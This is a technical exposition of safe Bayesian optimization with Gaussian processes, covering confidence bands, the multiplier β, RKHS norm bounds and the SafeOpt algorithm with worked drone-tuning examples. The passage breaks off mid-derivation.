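# Safe exploration with Gaussian processes: local variance and the global confidence multiplier

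## Safe exploration with a Gaussian process

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system by experiment when some experiments would do harm. One family of algorithms uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcome of every untried action and gives a standard deviation measuring the uncertainty of each prediction. The algorithm tries an action only if a pessimistic estimate, the prediction minus some multiple of the standard deviation, is above a safety limit. The standard deviation varies between actions, but the multiple, usually written β, is the same for all of them and is hard to choose.

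A quadrotor drone's controller turns sensor readings into motor commands and has a few adjustable numbers, which an engineer normally tunes by hand on the real machine. Bayesian optimization automates the tuning by fitting a statistical model to the flights so far and using it to pick the next setting to fly. But Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the most informative settings tend to lie far from the one that already works, so an ordinary optimizer flies unstable controllers early on and the drone crashes. They gave each flight a performance score and ruled out any setting whose score might fall below a floor. The floor serves as a proxy for avoiding crashes, because an unstable controller usually scores far worse than a stable one over a long enough flight. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026),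 in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a review covering 110 hardware studies, credit Berkenkamp and colleagues with bringing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics.

The formal problem comes from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the SafeOpt algorithm. The problem has a set D of inputs (here, controller settings), an unknown function f that assigns each input its true score, and a safety threshold h. The algorithm starts with a seed set, a few inputs already known to be safe. In round t it picks an input xₜ and receives yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ, the true score plus measurement noise. It should find an input with a high score, but every input it tries must satisfy f(xₜ) ≥ h. By contrast, in ordinary constrained optimization only the final answer has to satisfy the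 constraint, and the search may break it along the way.

Even if the seed setting scores comfortably above h, a setting one percent away may be unsafe, because nothing so far rules out a sharp drop in score between the two. An engineer could fly the seed setting a thousand times and learn its score almost exactly, and the data would still be consistent with any score at the neighbouring setting. Sui and colleagues call the problem without assumptions on f "clearly a hopeless task".

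The simplest useful assumption is that f has a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs, where d is the distance between them. If the seed setting scores 1 above the threshold and L = 2, every setting within distance 0.5 is safe. The algorithm can then measure those settings and take further steps from them. This method is sound but crude. L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in D, so one steep region shortens the steps everywhere. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, criticize Lipschitz assumptions in optimization on similar grounds and prefer Gaussian processes, which can express finer degrees of smoothness.

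### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process treats the values of f at any finite collection of inputs as jointly Gaussian random variables. Two functions specify it: a prior mean, which most papers set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

The amplitude s is the standard deviation of f(x) before any data arrive. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly two inputs stop being informative about each other: at distance ℓ the correlation is 0.61, and at 3ℓ it is 0.01. (Some authors leave out the 2 in the denominator, so the same number for ℓ can mean a different kernel.)

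Given n measurements y = (y₁, …, yₙ) at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the model's prediction at a new input x is again Gaussian, with posterior mean and variance

μ(x) = kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ kₙ(x).

Here kₙ(x) is the column of kernel values between x and the measured inputs, K is the n × n matrix of kernel values among the measured inputs, λ is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is the prior variance minus the amount explained by the measurements.

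With a single measurement the matrices shrink to numbers:

μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y₁ / (s² + λ) and σ²(x) = s² − k(x, x₁)² / (s² + λ).

Let s = ℓ = 1 and λ = 0.01, and suppose the seed setting x₁ = 0 returned a score of 1. At x = 0.5 the kernel value is exp(−0.125) = 0.8825. Then μ = 0.8825 / 1.01 = 0.874 and σ² = 1 − 0.8825² / 1.01 = 0.229, so σ = 0.478.

### The band and its multiplier

The algorithm uses these two functions to build a band, μ(x) ± βσ(x). The lower edge, μ(x) − βσ(x), is the lower confidence bound, and the algorithm counts an input as safe when this bound is at least h. If the true f lies inside the band, then f(x) ≥ μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h for every such input. The original SafeOpt also uses the Lipschitz constant to infer one input's safety from another's; Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the constant and relied on the band alone.

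With h = 0 and β = 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their drone, the single measurement above gives:

| Input x | μ(x) | σ(x) | μ(x) − 2σ(x) | Safe to try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.791 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.914 | 0.395 | 0.123 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.478 | −0.083 | no |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.797 | −0.994 | no |
| 3 | 0.011 | 1.000 | −1.989 | no |

The local part of the caution is σ(x), which is small near the data and rises to the prior amplitude away from them. The global part is β, which widens the confidence band by the same factor at every input, though it may change from round to round. In this example, with the same data and kernel, the safe set extends to x = 0.82 if β = 1, to 0.46 if β = 2 and to 0.31 if β = 3.

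Still with β = 2, the algorithm now tries x = 0.4 and measures a score of 0.9. At x = 0.5, the formula gives the first measurement a weight of −0.16 and the second a weight of 1.13, so the mean is 0.858. The standard deviation there drops from 0.478 to 0.124. The lower bound is now 0.610, so x = 0.5 has become safe to try, and the edge of the safe set has moved from 0.46 to about 0.88. The method explores by measuring inputs in the safe set, which can raise the lower bound at nearby inputs enough to make them safe too. With β = 3, the algorithm could not have tried x = 0.4, because it lay outside the safe set.

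The original papers use β for different quantities. Srinivas and colleagues, and later Sui and colleagues, write the band as μ(x) ± √β σ(x). Berkenkamp and colleagues write it as μ(x) ± βσ(x), the convention used here. Copying β = 2 from the second notation into the first therefore gives a band of μ(x) ± 1.41σ(x) instead of μ(x) ± 2σ(x). The meaning of B also varies. Here, B is an upper limit on the norm of f (defined next), whereas the theorems in the two √β papers use it for the squared norm.

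### The RKHS norm

The kernel's model of f can be wrong, so proving that the true f stays inside the band requires an assumption about f itself, usually about its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm is, loosely, a combined penalty on the size and roughness of f. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) work out this penalty for several kernels in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*. For the kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) in one dimension, the squared norm equals, up to constant factors, the integral of f² plus the integral of the squared slope of f. For smoother kernels, the norm also includes higher derivatives.

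The definition starts from finite sums of kernel bumps. If

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₘk(x, xₘ),

then its squared norm is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The RKHS consists of all such sums and their limits in this norm. The space is called "reproducing" because its inner product of f with the bump k(·, x) equals f(x).

The penalty is larger for steeper drops. Under the squared-exponential kernel with s = ℓ = 1, the smallest-norm function that equals 1 at some input and −1 at distance d from it is a suitably scaled kernel bump at the first input minus the same bump at the second. Its squared norm is 2 / (1 − k(d)), where k(d) is the kernel value at that distance. The norm is 1.4 for d = 3, 2.3 for d = 1, 5.1 for d = 0.4, and 20 for d = 0.1. Assuming ‖f‖ ≤ B with B = 5 therefore rules out a drop of that size within a distance of 0.4, but B = 25 does not.

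The norm bound also implies a Lipschitz constant. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most ‖f‖ times the RKHS distance between k(·, x) and k(·, x′). For the squared-exponential kernel in one dimension, that distance is at most s|x − x′|/ℓ, so L = Bs/ℓ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The original SafeOpt still takes L as a separate input, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes a known L as a typical assumption of such algorithms, in addition to the norm bound.

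### What the probability refers to

Measurements are noisy, so no algorithm of this kind can promise outright that the band holds. The promise takes the form

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every input x and every round t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the failure probability and the subscript t marks quantities that change as data arrive. It covers the whole run at once. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a one-in-twenty chance that the true function leaves the band anywhere, at any time. Leaving the band is a bound violation. A safety violation, an actual trial with f(xₜ) < h, is a separate event and often does not follow, since f may leave the band through the top, or at an input the algorithm never tries.

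The probability P can be interpreted in two ways. In the Bayesian interpretation, f is a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, and given the data, f(x) is Gaussian with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). At one chosen input, f(x) therefore lies within two standard deviations of μ(x) with probability of about 95%. The same reasoning extends to every input in every round, but with a larger multiplier. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assume that both the payoff and the safety constraint are draws from Gaussian process priors. A recent example from control, *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), rescales the model's error so that its variance is at most one, then picks β so that the largest rescaled error over the domain stays below β with a stated posterior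 probability.

In the frequentist reading, f is fixed and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, argue that control with safety guarantees needs a frequentist bound, because the engineer faces one particular machine whose behaviour is fixed, even if poorly known. For a warehouse of drones whose score functions are draws from the prior, a Bayesian guarantee with δ = 0.05 limits the failures across the warehouse to 5%, but the band could still fail on nearly every run for a few of the drones. The frequentist guarantee limits the failure rate to 5% for each drone separately, provided its score function satisfies ‖f‖ ≤ B. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that this guarantee would hold even if an adversary chose the function, as long as its norm stayed within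 the bound.

The frequentist guarantee is deterministic when measurements have no noise. Kanagawa and colleagues show that σ(x) then equals the largest possible prediction error at x over all functions of norm 1, so the error for a function of norm at most B is at most Bσ(x). SafeOpt with β = B is therefore safe with certainty, which *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) states as a theorem. Noise adds a further term to β.

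Neither reading is a special case of the other. Srinivas and colleagues note that a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because random draws are rougher than the functions in the space. So someone who believes the prior literally should expect every finite norm bound B to be wrong. Kanagawa and colleagues add that this holds only when the space is infinite-dimensional, and that under suitable conditions the draws do belong to a slightly larger RKHS. Sui and colleagues blur the distinction a little by saying that the norm assumption lets them model f as a sample from the process, but their safety theorem uses only the norm bound, the Lipschitz constant and conditions on the seed set and the noise.

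Sui and colleagues observe that on a finite grid of inputs, the norm is automatically finite for a broad class of kernels. But the guarantee requires a specific bound B that is at least as large as the true norm. On a grid with spacing 0.01, the cliff from 1 to −1 between neighbouring points has a norm of about 200, so the guarantee does not hold if B is assumed to be 5. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no known way to derive a valid bound from what engineers typically know about their systems.

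## What posterior variance responds to, and what it leaves to one number

The posterior variance, σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₙ(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹kₙ(x), depends only on the kernel, the noise variance λ and the inputs. The measured scores y appear in the formula for the posterior mean but not in this one. *Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, describes this as a property of the Gaussian distribution. With the kernel and λ fixed, an engineer who knows which settings a drone will fly with can compute σ everywhere before the first flight. In a real run the scores affect the variance indirectly, because the algorithm uses them to decide where to measure next.

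Suppose engineers test two drones at the same three settings, x = 0, 1 and 2. One returns the smooth scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and the other the jagged scores 2.0, 0.2, 2.0. With the same model as before (s = ℓ = 1, λ = 0.01, β = 2, h = 0), the predictions are:

| Input x | σ(x), both drones | Smooth: μ(x) | Smooth: lower bound | Jagged: μ(x) | Jagged: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 1.053 | 0.736 | 0.839 | 0.522 |
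| 1 | 0.099 | 1.102 | 0.905 | 0.252 | 0.055 |
| 1.5 | 0.158 | 1.180 | 0.864 | 0.839 | 0.522 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.695 | −0.762 | 2.079 | 0.622 |

The two bands have the same width at every input. At x = 3, one length scale past the last measurement, the rule certifies the jagged drone and rejects the smooth one, only because the jagged drone's last score was higher. Most engineers would worry more about the jagged drone, whose score moves by 1.8 between neighbouring settings. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, call it "clearly undesirable" that two wildly different functions get equally wide bands.

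### Refitting the kernel

The usual remedy is to refit the kernel to the data, most often by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. If the only free parameter is a factor c² multiplying both the kernel and λ, the best value is

c = √( yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y / n ),

which is the formula that Karvonen and colleagues give for noise-free data, with λ added. For the smooth drone c = 0.85 and for the jagged one c = 2.38. At x = 3 the jagged drone's lower bound falls from 0.622 to 2.079 − 2 × 1.734 = −1.389, so the setting is no longer certified. Refitting corrects the decision here, but it multiplies σ by 2.38 at every input, including any region where the jagged drone behaves perfectly well.

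Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023) show how large such a correction can be in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*. They fitted the amplitude of a simple kernel to noise-free samples of two functions, one rougher than the kernel implies and one smoother. Maximum likelihood multiplied the width of the band by 1.9 for the rough function and 0.26 for the smooth one. Cross-validation, which scores each amplitude by how well it predicts held-out points, multiplied the width by 2.2 and 0.14. For the smooth function, they judged the cross-validated band well calibrated and the maximum-likelihood band needlessly wide.

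A Student-t process builds a similar correction into the model. Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014), in *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, show that its predictive variance equals the Gaussian process variance times

(ν + q − 2) / (ν + n − 2), where q = yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

and ν controls how heavy the tails are. For ν = 5, the standard deviation grows by a factor of 1.83 for the jagged drone and shrinks by a factor of 0.93 for the smooth one. This too is one number for the whole space. Shah and colleagues prove that the same process results from a Gaussian process with a single unknown amplitude.

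Refitting the length scale has a similar limitation, because the standard kernels are stationary, meaning that k(x, x′) depends only on x − x′. A stationary kernel has one length scale for the whole domain, so data from one region determine how quickly f is assumed to vary everywhere else. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters*, illustrate this with a function that is almost linear except for one bump. The measurements fell mostly on the linear part, the inferred length scales were much too long, and the band of two standard deviations missed the bump. Averaging over many plausible length scales did not help.

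Safe exploration is poorly suited to learning the length scale from data, because it starts in a region already known to be safe. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) note in *PACSBO* that f is most likely to be irregular in unsafe regions, for instance because the dynamics there are unstable. The algorithm therefore learns its length scale from the part of the domain where f is smoothest. Karvonen and colleagues prove that refitting the amplitude limits how overconfident the band can become, but their theorem requires measurements that cover the domain fairly evenly, which a safe explorer cannot provide.

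*Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) describes an extreme case. If noise-free measurements all return the same score, maximum likelihood sends the length scale to infinity and the predictive variance to zero. An engineer who refitted the model this way after measuring a flat plateau around the seed setting would get a model that predicts the plateau's score over the whole domain with zero variance.

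### The scaling identity

The factor c in the refit acts exactly like a change in β. Let k̃ = c²k and λ̃ = c²λ. Then

μ̃(x) = c²kₙ(x)ᵀ (c²K + c²λI)⁻¹ y = μ(x)

σ̃²(x) = c²k(x, x) − c²kₙ(x)ᵀ (c²K + c²λI)⁻¹ c²kₙ(x) = c²σ²(x).

The mean stays the same and the standard deviation grows by a factor of c. For the norm, take f = Σᵢ αᵢk(·, xᵢ) and rewrite it in the new kernel as Σᵢ (αᵢ/c²) k̃(·, xᵢ). Its squared norm is then

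Σᵢ Σⱼ (αᵢαⱼ/c⁴) c²k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖f‖² / c²,

so the norm of the same function shrinks by a factor of c.

Multiplying the prior amplitude s by c and λ by c² leaves the posterior mean unchanged and multiplies σ(x) by c, so a band with multiplier β and the new kernel is identical to a band with multiplier cβ and the old one. For example, β = 3 with s = 1 and λ = 0.01 gives the same lower bound at every input as β = 2 with s = 1.5 and λ = 0.0225. A paper that reports β = 2 without its prior amplitude therefore doesn't fully specify the band. The band from the noise-free guarantee, ±Bσ(x), doesn't change under this scaling, because the norm bound B becomes B/c when σ(x) becomes cσ(x). Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore fix the prior variance at 1 and let B absorb any scaling.

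Fiedler and colleagues point out that their frequentist bounds hold for any admissible λ, whatever the real noise level, which enters β separately. Rescaling λ along with the kernel therefore does not require a false assumption about the noise.

Software can set a multiplier in the prior without anyone choosing it. If it divides the scores by their standard deviation and then sets s = 1, the amplitude in the original units equals that standard deviation. *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022) proposes automatically rescaling the kernel so that the average prior variance over the training inputs is 1. With either method, the same β can give different amounts of caution on different data sets.

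If the user raises the amplitude s but keeps λ fixed, the exchange is only approximate. In the earlier example with one measurement at x = 0, doubling s from 1 to 2 doubles σ at x = 3 and raises it from 0.478 to 0.945 at x = 0.5. At the measured input, σ stays at 0.100 because it depends almost entirely on the measurement noise there.

### The length scale as a source of caution

The length scale controls how fast the confidence band widens with distance from the data. After one noise-free measurement at distance d, σ = s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), which is close to sd/ℓ for small d. The mean changes only in proportion to d², so the lower bound initially falls at a rate of βs/ℓ. With β = B, this rate is the Lipschitz constant Bs/ℓ that the norm bound implies. So near the data, doubling the length scale relaxes the rule about as much as halving β. In the one-measurement example, doubling ℓ moves the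 edge of the safe set from 0.46 to 0.92, while halving β moves it to 0.82. Far from all data, the length scale stops mattering, and the band is ±βs around the prior mean.

A length scale that is too short is easier to correct for than one that is too long. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, use the fact that shortening the length scale from ℓ₀ to ℓ raises a function's norm by at most a factor of (ℓ₀/ℓ)^(d/2), where d here is the number of input dimensions. Halving the length scale raises the norm by a factor of at most 1.41 in one dimension and 5.7 in five. A user who picks too short a length scale can therefore restore the guarantee by multiplying B by this factor. There is no such bound for lengthening, because a function with a finite norm under a short length scale may have no finite norm under a longer one.

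A length scale that is too long can also inflate the noise estimate. In an example from *Regression*, the data came from a process with ℓ = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With ℓ forced to 3 and the other parameters refitted, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, so the model treated real variation in f as measurement error.

### What σ leaves out

With a fixed kernel, σ measures how well the existing measurements cover an input. *GP-Recipe* (2025), which applies Gaussian processes to numerical simulation, suggests that simpler measures of distance could be nearly as informative as σ for its purposes. It also cites studies that scale the uncertainty by local gradients of the data to capture rapid variation. This correction depends on measurements near the steep part.

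Some of the variation in σ also comes from the shape of the domain. An input at the edge has neighbours on one side only, so it tends to have a larger σ than an interior input with similar data around it. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026), in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, show that this leads variance-seeking algorithms to favour the corners, where inputs lack neighbours on one side in every dimension. They add that in safe Bayesian optimization it can make edge regions harder to certify, even if f behaves no differently there.

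Posterior variance also doesn't reflect local roughness, which is a more serious omission. Suppose f has two regions too far apart to be correlated, with one noise-free score of 1 in each. At distance 0.4 from either measurement, the model gives μ = 0.923 and σ = 0.385. In the gentle region the true score there is 0.95, which is inside the confidence interval for any β above 0.07. In the other region f drops sharply and the true score is −0.3, so the interval needs β = 3.18 to include it. With β = 2 the lower bound is 0.154 in both places, so the algorithm may step to the unsafe point. With β = 3.2 it avoids that point but can move only 0.31 at a time through the gentle region, where β = 1 would have allowed steps of 0.83.

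The norm bound makes this worse, because the norm adds up roughness over the whole domain. A function that drops from 1 to −0.3 over a distance of 0.4 has a norm of at least 3.3. A second such drop in a distant region roughly doubles the squared norm, so B must rise to at least 4.7 and the confidence band widens everywhere, including at the first drop. This is one reason Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm locally.

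σ also takes the kernel as correct. If the kernel is wrong, σ is the standard deviation of a prediction from the wrong model, and it can be small exactly where the model fails. The theorems behind β do not cover this either. As Fiedler and colleagues observe, they require the correct kernel as a given, and do not directly apply when the user infers its parameters from the same data.

σ also leaves out the stakes of an error, because it describes only how uncertain the score is, not how much harm a bad score would do. Two settings may have the same μ and σ even though an unsafe flight would force a restart at one and destroy the drone at the other. *Regression* explicitly separates uncertainty from harm. It presents the predictive distribution first, without reference to any loss, and introduces a loss function only when someone has to make a decision. In the Bayesian interpretation, the chance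 that f(x) lies below μ(x) − βσ(x) is 2.3% for β = 2 and 0.13% for β = 3. An engineer might accept 2.3% where failure means a restart and insist on 0.13% where it would destroy the drone, but a single β sets the same probability everywhere.

β and h have to account for all of this. In the frequentist theorems, β has to cover the norm bound, the noise and the failure probability δ. Fiedler and colleagues note that each of these has a clear meaning, but that nobody has a principled way to derive a constant β from real-world properties. The user has to add any allowance for a wrong kernel by judgement. The threshold h is the natural place to account for how bad a failure would be. Raising h by 0.2 adds the same margin at every input, however many measurements are nearby, while raising β adds margin only in proportion to σ. A user who knows where failures would be worst can also set a higher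 threshold there.

### Making σ more local

A defender of the method can reply that the kernel doesn't have to be stationary. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, defines a non-stationary kernel as one that depends on absolute location or has properties that vary across the input space. It gives phase transitions in materials as an example that needs one, and warns that ignoring such variation can make the uncertainty estimates inaccurate.

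The simplest construction replaces the constant c in the scaling identity with a positive function c(x), so that k̃(x, x′) = c(x)c(x′)k(x, x′). Without noise, the same algebra gives σ̃(x) = c(x)σ(x), so a constant β with this kernel acts as a local multiplier βc(x). In the two-region example, c = 1.7 around the cliff and c = 0.5 in the gentle region would make β = 2 work in both, with effective multipliers of 3.4 and 1. The method can therefore be more cautious in some regions than in others, but the user has to know in advance where the cliffs are to choose c(x). The guarantee also needs a norm bound under the new kernel, where the norm of f equals the norm of f/c under the old one. Learning c(x) from data has the same difficulty as refitting, because the measurements come from the safe region and c matters most outside it.

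*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) describes a separate refinement in which the noise variance is a function λ(x) of the input. The term λI in the formulas then becomes a diagonal matrix with one noise level per measurement, and σ stays larger around the noisier measurements. The user has to know or estimate λ(x), and the resulting σ still contains no information about how rough f is.

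A safety proof that allows for heavy-tailed noise that varies with the input may still not make the caution local. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) handles such noise with an algorithm that, in each round, draws many samples from the noise distribution and takes the largest as a bound on the actual noise. The user must therefore be able to sample the noise, and must also know the norm of f. The algorithm combines the bounds from all rounds so far into a single βₜ, so one very noisy measurement at one end of the domain also raises the multiplier at the other end.

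## SafeOpt: choosing experiments from a safe set

The lower confidence bound determines which inputs are safe to try, and SafeOpt chooses one of them for the next experiment. To guide this choice, it recomputes three sets in every round: the inputs it certifies as safe, the safe inputs that could be the best, and the safe inputs whose measurement could enlarge the safe set. According to Stenger and colleagues, SafeOpt's use of confidence bounds is the most popular way to find the safe set.

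### One round of the algorithm

At the start of round t, the confidence band at input x is the interval

Qₜ(x) = [ μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) + βₜσₜ₋₁(x) ].

SafeOpt intersects this interval with those of all earlier rounds,

Cₜ(x) = Cₜ₋₁(x) ∩ Qₜ(x),

starting from C₀(x) = [h, ∞) for inputs in the seed set and from the whole real line for all others. If the interval at some setting is [0.2, 1.0] in one round and [0.1, 0.8] in the next, the algorithm keeps [0.2, 0.8]. Below, lowₜ(x) and highₜ(x) are the two ends of Cₜ(x), and wₜ(x) is its width.

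Because of the intersection, lowₜ(x) can only rise and highₜ(x) can only fall. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), which adapts SafeOpt, explains that the algorithm needs a safe set that never shrinks, even if the uncertainty grows in a later round. The uncertainty can grow because βₜ may increase. If every interval contains the true score, so does their intersection. But if β is too small and the lower end of one interval lies above the true score, the algorithm keeps that mistaken bound whatever it measures afterwards.

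The safe set consists of the inputs that the Lipschitz constant L connects to an input already certified:

Sₜ = { x′ ∈ D : lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x ∈ Sₜ₋₁ }.

Within it, the potential maximizers are the inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound:

Mₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : highₜ(x) ≥ the largest lowₜ(x′) over x′ ∈ Sₜ }.

A setting with an upper bound of 0.7, for example, drops out once another safe setting has a lower bound of 0.8.

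The potential expanders are the safe inputs that might make at least one new input safe:

Gₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : highₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ ∈ D outside Sₜ }.

The test for expanders uses the safe-set formula with the upper bound in place of the lower one. In the running example (s = ℓ = 1, λ = 0.01, β = 2, h = 0), a single score of 1 at x = 0 gives the seed an interval from 0.79 to 1.19. With L = 2, the algorithm certifies every setting within 0.40 of the seed as safe. If the seed's true score were 1.19, settings up to 0.59 away would be safe, so the seed is an expander if the grid has a setting between 0.40 and 0.59 away from it.

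SafeOpt then measures the candidate with the widest interval,

xₜ = the input in Mₜ ∪ Gₜ with the largest wₜ(x).

A user can stop the run when every candidate's interval is narrower than some tolerance ε. The algorithm recommends the safe input with the highest lower bound.

Sui and colleagues show why the expanders matter by comparing SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that always measures the safe input with the highest upper bound. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process, started from 100 random safe seeds on each and gave both algorithms 100 rounds. Both rarely measured unsafe inputs, but SafeOpt found better inputs on average. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it skipped inputs at the edge of the safe set that scored only slightly above the threshold, even though measuring them would have let it expand the safe set into the region beyond.

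### With and without a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped L, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune, and kept only the lower-bound rule from the earlier examples:

Sₜ = { x ∈ D : μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜσₜ₋₁(x) ≥ h }.

They also use the current interval without intersecting it with earlier ones, so a lower-than-expected measurement can remove inputs from the safe set. To decide whether x is an expander, their algorithm adds an imaginary noise-free measurement at x, equal to the upper bound there, and checks whether any new inputs would then qualify as safe. Because each check requires a new model, the algorithm saves time by checking only the inputs whose intervals are wider than that of every potential maximizer. It starts with the widest and stops at the first expander.

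In the running example on a grid with spacing 0.1, the safe set after the first measurement runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and every setting in it could still be the best. The intervals are widest at the two ends, so x = 0.4 is a valid choice for the second experiment. With the earlier score of 0.9, the safe set then runs from −0.6 to 0.8. The interval is now 1.61 wide at −0.6 and 1.08 wide at 0.8, so the next experiment is at −0.6, on the other side of the seed.

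The two rules give similar results at first. With L = 2, the Lipschitz constant implied by a norm bound of 2 in this example, the original rule certifies settings up to 0.40 after the first measurement, and the lower-bound rule up to 0.46. After the second measurement, the limits are 0.75 and 0.88. The lower-bound rule gains because it uses both measurements together to predict the score beyond them, while the original rule assumes the steepest possible drop from one input. If the user had cautiously set L = 5, the first step under the original rule would have been only 0.16.

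Researchers disagree about whether to keep the Lipschitz bound L. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) argues that L is an additional safety-critical parameter that users typically do not know, and that it stays fixed while a Gaussian process can adapt to local smoothness. It also criticizes SafeOpt for using experiments to expand the safe set in directions that cannot contain the optimum. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) argues that an algorithm should use a Lipschitz bound if the user has one, and presents a variant whose safety depends on L and a noise bound instead of β. In practice, the lower-bound rule has become the default. The Python library SafeOpt uses it unless the user supplies L, and sets β to 2 by default.

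### What the theorem promises

The best setting of all may lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, where no cautious algorithm can reach it. Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against the best value that an algorithm could reach safely. Suppose it can learn f to within ε at any input it is allowed to try. Starting from a set S of safe inputs, it can then certify

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x ∈ D : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ ∈ S }.

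Starting from the seed set S₀ and repeating this step until it adds no more points gives the reachable set. The benchmark f*_ε is the highest value of f on that set.

The theorem has the following conditions. D is finite, the seed set is not empty, and every seed is safe. The function f has Lipschitz constant L and an RKHS norm within the bound B. The noise has mean zero given everything that happened before, and its size never exceeds a known limit. The algorithm uses the sequence βₜ that the confidence theorem prescribes for these quantities and for the failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two statements hold together:

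- f(xₜ) ≥ h in every round t, so the algorithm never tries an unsafe input.
- From some round t* onwards, the recommended input has a value of at least f*_ε − ε.

If the true function lies inside every interval, the first statement follows by induction. The seeds are safe by assumption. For any certified input x, f(x) ≥ lowₜ(x), and f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′. So if lowₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, then f(x′) ≥ h.

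For the second statement, the proof divides the run into stages during which the safe set stays the same. Within a stage the interval at the chosen input keeps narrowing. Once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next measurement enlarges the safe set or the algorithm has already certified everything reachable. Every enlargement adds at least one input, so the number of stages is at most the size of the reachable set plus one. In the notation used here, t* is the first round for which

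t* / (β² γ) ≥ C (N + 1) / ε²,

where β and γ take their values at round t*, and N is the number of inputs reachable if f could be learned exactly. The information gain γ measures how much t* measurements can reveal about f, and C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ) depends on the noise variance.

The bound on the number of experiments contains the square of the multiplier β, so doubling β at least quadruples the bound. The theorem shows that the search eventually succeeds, but its bound is too loose for planning a day of flights. For λ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 reachable inputs, the bound is about 3.5 million experiments, even if β were only 2 and γ only 5.

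The safety guarantee carries over to the lower-bound rule, where it requires a valid band but not L. The guarantee of progress is harder to carry over. Sui and colleagues consider a combined rule that certifies an input if either test succeeds, and state that a variant of the theorem holds with N + 1 replaced by the size of the whole domain. They add that one can in practice set L to infinity and rely on the band alone. But then the reachable set in their definition shrinks to the seed set, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than the best seed. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) closes this gap by defining reachability without L. An input is reachable under this definition if every well-behaved Gaussian process would allow the algorithm to get there safely from the seed.

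### How far one measurement reaches

The effect of β on exploration is easiest to calculate for the lower-bound rule after one noise-free measurement. Let the prior mean and the threshold both be zero, let the amplitude be 1, and suppose that the seed scores m. At distance r from the seed, the squared-exponential kernel has the value k = exp(−r²/(2ℓ²)). The posterior mean is mk and the standard deviation is √(1 − k²), so the rule certifies the input if

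mk ≥ β√(1 − k²).

Squaring both sides and solving for k² gives k² ≥ 1 / (1 + m²/β²). Since k² = exp(−r²/ℓ²), the rule certifies everything within the radius

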